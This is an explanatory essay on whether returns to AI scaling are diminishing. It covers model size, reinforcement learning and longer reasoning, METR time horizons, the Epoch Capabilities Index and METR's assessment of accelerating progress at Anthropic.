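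The comparison between Llama 3 8B and Falcon also changes two things at once, the size of the model and the date of its methods. Meta's engineers had cleaner data, trained longer per parameter and used better post-training techniques. Llama 3 8B's win shows that those improvements outweighed Falcon's advantage in size. Testing whether size has stopped helping requires a large model built with the new methods too, and Meta made one at the same time. Llama 3 70B took nearly nine times the compute of Llama 3 8B. Its pretrained version scored 79.5 per cent on MMLU, compared with 66.6 per cent for the smaller model, so it made about two fifths fewer mistakes. Meta gave the larger model somewhat more recent text, so the match is not perfect, but it is much closer than the match with Falcon.

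Model size can still matter when a newer, smaller model outperforms an older, larger one, just as engine size still matters even though a 2024 car may be faster than a 1974 car with a bigger engine. But better methods weaken the practical case for building larger models. A developer that can match last year's largest model with a fifth of the compute may reasonably spend its next dollar on improving methods.

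Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, reran Hooker's analysis on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. For each test, they tracked the best score that any model of up to 13 billion parameters had reached by a given date and counted the larger models that fell below it. On the first version, which Hooker had used, the best models' scores had converged on many of the tests, and by the later periods extra compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. Zhang's group thought these tests were either too old or badly contaminated, meaning the questions had leaked into the models' training data.

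On the harder second version, the answer depended on the test. They estimated the score that the top 2 per cent of 13-billion-parameter models would reach:

| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition problems) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge and reasoning) | 15% | 52% |

Small models scored nearly full marks on the mathematics test, so many larger models scored below them. Larger models kept much more of their lead over small ones on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions.

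The likely reason is that a model has to store facts in its parameters, so a small one runs out of room, whereas developers can teach a way of solving problems after pretraining. The group's other results fit this explanation. Even the best later training raised scores only slightly on MMLU-Pro, but it raised them greatly on the mathematics problems. GPT-4.5's scores also fit, since it beat o3-mini on factual questions but did much worse on competition mathematics.

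Even the mathematics result is weaker evidence against size than it appears. In the group's fitted statistical model, multiplying the parameters by a given factor improved the late-period odds of a right answer more on MATH Level 5 than on MMLU-Pro. But a model that already scores 94 per cent can gain at most six points, so the improvement hardly shows in its score. The group also tested some 2,400 more models released up to March 2026. The best mathematics scores had risen mainly among models with the most pretraining compute, with little sign of a general rise among smaller ones. Newer methods were therefore helping large models most on the test where small models seemed to have caught up.

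Some of the group's findings support the sceptics. The group reduced the six tests to three underlying components, which together accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in scores, and only the first rose clearly with compute. Among leading commercial models, GPQA scores tended to improve with pretraining compute, but mathematics scores did not.

All of this evidence is observational, as Zhang's group stress. Developers chose which models to build and submit, and some trained their models with the leaderboard in mind. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 per cent on a reasoning test, while the next best model with the same base scored 36 per cent. The group did not investigate the cause, but a model this small is more likely to have learned the test than to be a real exception to the scaling laws.

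### Other grounds for scepticism

Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) that diminishing returns will make models converge, so that developers with modest budgets end up close to the leaders. Hoffmann's curve shows how this can happen. If the leader always has a thousand times the follower's compute, its loss will always be about 35 per cent as far above the floor as the follower's. If the follower starts 0.25 above the floor, as Chinchilla was, the leader starts about 0.09 above it, and the gap is 0.16. The gap shrinks to 0.06 once both have increased their compute a thousandfold, and to 0.02 after another thousandfold increase.

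The paper's argument is theoretical and assumes that the models' task is to predict one fixed kind of text, so it does not cover what RL adds. It also assumes that small differences in loss matter little. The leader in this example always has about a third of the follower's avoidable loss, which could remain a large practical advantage if valuable tasks require long chains of steps without a mistake. The paper gives a reason to doubt that a lead in compute will last as a commercial advantage, but it does not give a reason to doubt that more compute produces a better model, since the larger model is better at every point.

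In March 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited Meta and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, as evidence that scaling is not enough, in *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*. He judged Meta's latest model good but not great, and well short of what Mark Zuckerberg had wanted. Musk had just admitted that xAI was "not built right first time around" and said he was rebuilding it from the foundations, after most of its founders had left. Marcus called the two efforts among the most expensive scientific experiments in history and urged the field to try the alternatives he had proposed in 2020.

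Meta's and xAI's troubles are decent evidence for the claim in Marcus's title, that scaling is not all you need, which few people at the leading companies would now deny. They are weaker evidence about whether scaling still helps a team with a good recipe. Marcus gives no scores or compute figures, and a company that loses most of its founders has problems that have little to do with scaling laws. Scaling laws also don't imply that every company with enough money will have a good recipe. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview only weeks after Marcus's piece.

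The most official statement of scepticism about scaling came from the AI100 panel in November 2026. According to Constantin, the panel cited the shortage of text and the cost of compute, and thinks the next gains will come from better algorithms, longer reasoning and smaller models. Its agreement with Hooker is not independent confirmation, because she was one of its 12 members. The panel did not expect progress to fade. Smith lists among its conclusions that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if it continues, the next five should surprise people just as much. The panel also wrote that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it.

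### A controlled comparison

To measure the returns to size, a developer would train a family of models that differ only in compute, with each using perhaps ten times as much as the last. The models would share the same design, mixture of training text, and balance between parameters and tokens, and the developer would tune each one equally carefully. The developer would then give them all the same further training and evaluate them on tests that had never been public and were hard enough to leave the largest model room to improve. If size had stopped helping, the largest models would score below the curve fitted to the smaller ones.

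Repeating the exercise with an older recipe would also answer Hooker's question. Better methods might raise scores by a similar amount at every size, or they might help small models most and so reduce the gain from added size. Comparing a new small model with an old large one does not show which is true.

Researchers have published some measurements of how performance changes with training compute. Kaplan's and Hoffmann's groups did so for loss, as did OpenAI for GPT-4. For test scores, Zhang and colleagues cite Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute when other conditions are held fixed. The largest example is probably Meta's. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes using small models to forecast the flagship model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The forecast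 extrapolated across four orders of magnitude of compute and slightly underestimated the score of the flagship, which has 405 billion parameters and took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

No developer has published anything similar for a model as large as Mythos Preview, which Greenblatt guesses used about 25 times as much compute as Meta's flagship. Developers surely have much of the data, because they train small models to plan the large ones, but they treat it as a trade secret. METR saw some of Anthropic's internal evidence on the causes of its progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what the investigators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

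## Returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) and test-time compute as well as pretraining. Models that get a lot of both are usually called reasoning models. More compute keeps helping at both stages, but each further gain takes much more compute than the last, and how much more varies widely by task.

### How RL trains a reasoning model

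In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an Alibaba model that had only been through pretraining, on 48,000 mathematics problems. At each of 200 training steps, the model received 512 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each one, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. A program then marked the attempts.

The training algorithm, GRPO, makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how it scores against the other 15 attempts at the same problem. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems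 that the model sometimes but not always solves, and they need harder ones as it improves.

RL gives a model much less feedback than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets a correction for every token, while in RL it may write 10,000 tokens and find out only whether the final answer was right. Toby Ord, in *How well does RL scale* (2025), estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

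RL can reward a solution that nobody has written down. Researchers disagree about how often it does so, and how often it just makes a model favour methods it already had. Cheng's group compared 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after RL. The model used an average of 2.7 distinct strategies per question after RL, down from 3.2. But 12.7 per cent of its later answers followed a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 earlier ones. This suggests that RL may have taught the model new strategies, though the original model might have shown the same ones in a larger sample.

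The group also gave both versions up to 1,024 tries at each problem. The most common result was that the RL-trained model did better on its first try but solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, which the original model rarely solved in one try, RL raised the success rate from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on the first try and from 34 to 51 per cent within 1,024. If RL only changes how often a model uses strategies it already has, its gains should run out once the model reliably picks the best of them, and further progress would have to come from pretraining. These results don't settle whether RL does more than that, and 200 steps on a 14-billion-parameter model is a small run by the standards of the leading companies.

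### Compute spent on each answer

Longer reasoning lets a model try an approach, check the result, and start again if it finds a mistake. Each additional token adds to the compute required.

Running many attempts helps because one may succeed where the others fail. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance and 44 give 99 per cent, but if p is zero, more attempts don't help. Someone still has to recognise the right answer, which is easy for a program with good tests or a proof that a computer can check, but hard for a medical question.

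OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made spending on both RL and test-time compute look attractive. RL compute had started so low that a developer could multiply it by ten with little effect on total costs. Test-time compute could improve a model without more training, and customers paid for it. The Obsolete Newsletter noted in November 2024 that OpenAI charged six times as much per token for o1-preview as for GPT-4o. It also quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

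Test-time compute is a much less efficient substitute for training compute in language models. Ord cites estimates that it takes about 1,000 times more test-time compute to match the benefit of 100 times more training compute. People dispute whether reasoning models count as a different method, but they are still language models, and they arrived at the same time as the news reports of disappointing pretraining runs.

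### Ord's estimates

In October 2025, Ord published two essays on where the gains of reasoning models come from. The first, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Ord assumed it was built on. "Inference" means running a model after training.

One of his charts shows scores on MATH Level 5 against the number of tokens the model wrote. The token axis is logarithmic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results at different reasoning lengths fall on a nearly straight line, and the older model sits slightly below it. Ord measured the vertical gap between the older model and the line and got 6 percentage points. This is what RL added at the same answer length. Moving along the line to answers about 30 times as long added another 28 points. Longer reasoning therefore accounts for 28 of the 34 points,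 or 82 per cent. He did the same for two other tests:

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

These shares are a fair guide to who pays, since the customer pays for longer reasoning with every question, but a poor guide to causes. Ord himself says RL taught the model to make good use of the longer reasoning, so without RL most of the second column would disappear too. He also had only one pair of models to compare.

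In the second essay, Ord compares test-time compute with RL compute, using charts that OpenAI published with o1. On AIME, 100 times more test-time compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent. Ord found similar climbs for other models and tests, though he notes that some level off sooner. By contrast, 100 times more RL compute raised o1's score only from about 33 to 66 per cent. He concluded that going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times more RL compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase. The estimated multiple ranges from about 4,000 to 11,000, depending on which chart one uses and whether one fits a straight line or an S-curve.

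RL was still a bargain, because developers began with so little of it. Suppose RL starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step:

| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

According to Ord, each row brings roughly the same improvement. The first tenfold increase adds 9 per cent to the training bill, while the last multiplies it by nine. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the third row in July 2025, and Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind. He expected at most one more cheap tenfold increase.

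Ord then tried to estimate how much more compute RL alone would need to produce another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. That jump took about 100 times more pretraining compute, which he equates to 1,000 times more test-time compute and therefore to a million times more RL compute. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing each of its 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that trained it. Ord concluded that RL was near its effective limit and that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. He later agreed that this had come across more strongly than he intended.

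### Replies to Ord

Commenters on *How well does RL scale* objected that RL compute and test-time compute are not interchangeable. One argued that GPT-5 with a huge test-time budget is much better than GPT-4 with the same budget, because RL raises the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but said his point was that developers must then pay for both the RL and the longer reasoning. The commenter found this reasonable but less surprising, since models could still keep gaining abilities as long as someone paid for the longer reasoning.

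Ord and the commenter still disagreed about who would pay. Ord estimates that many consumers spend about $1 a day on AI. If the next big improvement needs 1,000 times more test-time compute, it would cost them $1,000 a day, and he doubts that most people would pay much more than $10. The commenter thought customers would pay much more for a model that could finish much longer jobs. That seems more likely for companies than for consumers, and Ord accepts that it might happen in areas such as coding. Neither thought that the answers would stop improving.

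Another commenter found a gap in Ord's explanation of why RL scales badly. If RL needs 10,000 times more compute than pretraining to learn the same thing, its whole curve shifts along a logarithmic axis but stays just as steep. The slope is lower only if RL becomes less efficient as training continues. That might happen because answers get longer during training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1, they grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute gives only ten times the steps, which is enough to halve the slope.

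The commenter guessed that the power relating RL compute to pretraining compute would turn out to be 1.5 to 2, instead of Ord's 3. Matching 100 times more pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, instead of a million times more. Ord's million-fold figure is therefore his least reliable one, because it multiplies several rough conversions together.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees with Ord that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to get a gain, when a model can solve the task at all. It questions his figure for RL because OpenAI removed the numbers from the axes of its o1 charts, showed few data points, and had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it used so little. In one study of RL methods, a better recipe more than doubled the slope of performance against compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1's.

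Ord has since described more room for growth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, from February 2026, he wrote that RL could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that, because OpenAI had already shown with GPT-4.5 that it could afford a run ten times larger. He added that RL mostly improves skills that a computer can check, so benchmarks now overstate progress on everything else.

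### Straight lines and S-curves

Companies have since reported steady returns to RL. Meta said in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's success rate on training tasks rose log-linearly with the number of RL steps, and that the model also improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen. Microsoft AI (2026) describes "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" as the aim of its own RL system. On a log-linear trend, each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, so returns to compute diminish, but gains continue until the model reaches the maximum score. Meta's chart plots gains against steps, not compute. If the model's answers grew longer during training, as R1's did, the gain per unit of compute was smaller than the chart suggests.

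The main alternative is an S-curve that flattens out:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the score, R₀ is the starting score, and C is the RL compute. A is the level at which the curve flattens, C_mid is the compute that gets the model halfway from R₀ to A, and B is the steepness of the curve. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* explains that researchers fit A, B and C_mid to the early part of a run and use them to predict the rest. It describes these fits as far less informative than the scaling laws for pretraining.

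Cheng's group tested both formulas by fitting each to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were almost indistinguishable. After that, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the performance of one also trained on code began to flatten, as the S-curve predicts. A developer therefore can't tell from the early part of a run whether a plateau is coming. Both runs started from the same model, so the plateau depended on the training problems and is not a limit on RL in general.

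Test scores stop at 100 per cent, which makes the returns to RL harder to judge. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, for programs that play two video games. Each tenfold increase in RL compute added 220 to 240 points, so the program with more compute would win nearly four out of five comparisons. The trend held for compute up to 100 times that used in the small experiments. These were not language models, and the researchers doubt that every RL task follows such a law.

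### How far longer work helps

Ord's climb from 20 to 80 per cent came from tests where longer reasoning helps unusually much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this benefit varies. The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five tests. They gave each model far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and let it submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the model whether each submission was right. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on.

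The table gives the average gain from the top of the usual budget to the new limit. The last column spreads that gain evenly over the increase in tokens.

| Test | Increase in tokens | Gain | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 points | about 12 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 points | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 points | about 6 |
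| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 points | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 points | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small only because its budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. On HealthBench, all six stopped improving within the usual budget. Even the highest of these rates is well below the 30 points per tenfold increase in Ord's example, partly because the models had already made their fastest gains within the usual budgets. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the team used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

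The budget at which a curve flattened often depended on the model's generation. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving up to larger budgets. The newer models gained mainly by solving problems the older ones could not, and by solving them more reliably. They did not consistently use fewer tokens. In a simulated 32-step cyberattack, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it got stuck early, and Claude Mythos Preview did so because it had already completed most of the steps.

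McFadyen's group warn against reading these plateaus as limits of the tests or the models, partly because of how they set up the runs. They stopped a run once the model had given three equivalent answers in a row, and more than nine in ten unsolved runs without feedback on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended that way. A different set-up might have pushed the model towards new ideas. Longer runs had barely improved the success rate on HealthBench, but splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts raised it from 50 to 78 per cent. They counted a success if any of the ten attempts was good enough, so a patient who could not tell which answer to trust would gain less.

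Tasks that take hours show a similar pattern. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up software, and recorded the best score each model had reached at regular checkpoints. They described the results with a formula for the odds of success, which are the score divided by the distance to a full score:

score / (1 − score) = e^A × (t / t₀)^κ

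Here t is the time spent, t₀ is the first checkpoint, A sets the starting score and κ sets how fast the model improves. Doubling the time multiplies the odds by 2^κ. Ord's figures fit the same kind of curve. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 16. If that takes 100 times the compute, κ is about 0.6, and if it takes 10,000 times, κ is about 0.3.

A and κ depended on different abilities, so a model's early score did not reliably predict how much it would gain from more time. On formal mathematics tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started with similar scores and then diverged. The formula, fitted to the first part of each run, predicted later scores to within about 2.3 points, a modest improvement on the 3.1 points from assuming that scores would not change.

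Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between the early and late stages, as the time allowed grew two-and-a-half to threefold. Over the same runs, the share of models that improved on a given task in each interval fell from 83 to 48 per cent. This share is more informative than the average, which could not have fallen because the group recorded the best score so far. The group put this finding to practical use with a rule for estimating whether a run is still worth its cost. In tests on recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the time and lost only 2 to 3 per cent of the score. For a company that pays for every hour, stopping early is sensible even when a longer run would have scored higher.

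### Larger reasoning models

Developers can also give a reasoning model more parameters. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The simple tasks were to add up a list of numbers, check whether brackets match, say whether a string of digits contains an even number of ones, and find the item at a given position in a list. The lists ranged from 2 to 500 items, with 100 examples at each length.

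Success fell roughly exponentially as the lists got longer. On addition, the estimated length over which a model's success rate dropped by a fixed proportion was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, so 47 times the parameters gave about 14 times the length. The fitted exponent was 0.69, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.53 to 0.85, so doubling the parameters multiplied the length by about 1.6. Larger models did not reach correct answers in fewer tokens.

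The group conclude that their results cast doubt on "naive scaling", but the diminishing returns they found are fairly mild, and a power law with an exponent of 0.69 does not suggest a ceiling. Under that law, ten times the parameters would let a model of any size handle lists nearly five times as long. The tasks are also weak evidence about research or office work, since a few lines of code solve all of them. The five models came from two families, Qwen and Llama, which makes it harder to attribute the differences to size alone.

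### Falling prices

None of these studies found a ceiling on what RL or longer reasoning can achieve. They measured what the gains cost, and the cost of getting the same result falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of running benchmarks on current and older models, and found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI estimates a similar rate. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of the problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months.

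At those rates, a score that costs 100 times too much today becomes affordable in two to three years. Epoch AI cautions that the decline in cost may slow, and that benchmarks overstate the abilities of the small models responsible for much of it. These models are trained to imitate larger ones and tend to be less reliable outside the tests.

Falling prices help less at the frontier, where each new ability is expensive at first. Gundlach's group notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. Ord expects developers to increase test-time compute for most customers only as fast as efficiency improves. He estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a tenfold increase in compute at a constant price would take about two years. At that pace, and with the gains McFadyen's group measured, longer reasoning alone would add about 6 points a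 year on FrontierMath and almost nothing on HealthBench.

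## How fast capabilities have improved each year

To judge whether progress has slowed over many years, researchers rely mainly on METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both stay useful longer than any single benchmark, because the best models reach a single benchmark's ceiling too soon to show a long-term trend.

### Time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the model.

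People with relevant expertise did the tasks first, against the clock. The tasks were all in software or research, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives their range as one second to 16 hours. Each model then tried every task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve can be written as:

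p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A success rate of 80 per cent means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/b). Todd puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon at about 14 hours and its 80 per cent horizon at about 1 hour, which makes b about 0.5. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore fails about one in five tasks that would take a person an hour.

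The 50 per cent horizon has grown enormously. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

| Model | Release | 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

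METR's first study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is a little over threefold a year, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. The table also shows growth speeding up. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, about every four from o1 to GPT-5, and about every three from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

METR updated its tasks in January 2026, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an online essay about the update, estimates that time horizons have recently doubled about every 3.5 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Its author expected the old pace to return in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a large share of training compute and developers could no longer scale it up cheaply. Even then, the author argued, the faster period would have added about two years' worth of progress at the old pace, without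 any extra growth in compute costs.

### Running out of hard tasks

The most recent estimates are the least reliable. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate a model's horizon precisely, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes, and METR acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the newest models. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might move the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

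The upper end of METR's estimate drifts upwards instead of levelling off as an exam score would, which can make progress look faster than it is. The 50 per cent readings alone are not enough to tell whether progress sped up in early 2026.

The 80 per cent horizon is a better guide for now, because it depends on shorter tasks, and METR has plenty of those. On that measure, Opus 4.6 was on trend or slightly below it. Todd expected Claude Mythos Preview to reach about 6 hours if it was as far ahead as Anthropic's scores implied. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives its figure on METR's chart as 4 hours, which is below Todd's figure but about four times that of a model released two months earlier.

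Adding harder tasks is expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, and few experienced programmers can leave their jobs for a month to do it. Lee calculates that if horizons merely kept doubling every six or seven months, models would manage 40-hour tasks in 2027 and 160-hour tasks in 2028, but METR's current tasks could not confirm either.

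### Marcus's objection to the method

Soon after METR's first chart went viral in 2025, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejected its approach in their essay *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praise METR's tasks but call the chart's vertical axis arbitrary. The time people take to count the words in a passage, for example, depends almost entirely on the passage's length. Marcus and Davis think one reasonable collection of tasks could give GPT-4 a horizon of 30 seconds and another 20 minutes, so its official figure of 4 minutes means very little. They add that METR tested only software tasks, on which developers have probably concentrated their training, and that nobody should use the graph to predict what AI will do in general.

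A time horizon of 4 minutes doesn't mean that a model can do whatever a person can do in 4 minutes. But if a different collection of tasks made every model's horizon five times longer, the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would change only if the new tasks favoured some models over others, which could happen with work unlike software. METR has since applied a version of its method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use, though it warns that much of this data is less robust.

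The graph has also predicted software ability reasonably well. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Extending METR's seven-month trend from there would have forecast about 5 hours for February 2026, which is the very bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. Marcus and Davis also complained that METR had bypassed peer review, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* has since appeared at NeurIPS, a leading peer-reviewed conference. Neither point supports extrapolating from software to all cognitive work, which their essay mainly criticized.

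### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have been tested on all 37 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of scores. A model rates highly if it does well on benchmarks that are hard for other strong models. Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on the old ones, so the index has no fixed ceiling. The units mean little by themselves, and Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.

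Naam's rule of thumb is that each five-point gain has come with one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon, so a steady number of points a year means exponential growth in the length of tasks. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian site iXBT, reports Epoch AI's estimate that the pace since late 2024 has been 14 points a year. By Naam's rule, that is a doubling about every four months, close to the recent trend on METR's tasks.

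The ECI's speed-up in early 2024 was also about twofold. The two measures are not fully independent, since both rely on work with checkable answers, but both show progress speeding up in 2024 and neither has shown it slowing since. It is harder to tell whether progress has sped up again. Epoch AI tests for acceleration by fitting several types of trend, including a straight line, a line with one break and an exponential curve, and these can look much alike over a couple of years.

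### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about pace comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

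Diminishing returns gave METR reason to doubt that Anthropic's progress could speed up much. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German translation of part of the report, explains that progress depends heavily on compute, so a clear speed-up would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

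METR found that Anthropic's scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

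When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4 times. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, so that part of the later rise was catching up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, develops the catching-up reading. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and at the time the OpenAI trend was effectively the industry trend. Anthropic's scores showed no such break until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same gain from large-scale RL, arriving a year later. METR itself thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, which leaves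 room for this explanation. It predicts that Anthropic's pace will soon settle down, as the gains from cheap RL run out. A speed-up that came from AI doing research should last longer.

Another reader redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that one jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before, fits the data quite well. On this reading, Anthropic's progress still sped up, but by less than METR's headline figure.

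### What caused the speed-up

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up, but called that figure substantially uncertain. AI helped mostly by assisting researchers, since models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates, with some saying in informal polls in October that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a researcher who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Progress also depends on compute for experiments, so Anthropic had estimated, according to Todd, that even quadrupling its researchers' productivity would less than double the pace of progress.

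According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's speed-up, though their analysis leaves open how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff and on running thousands of small experiments.

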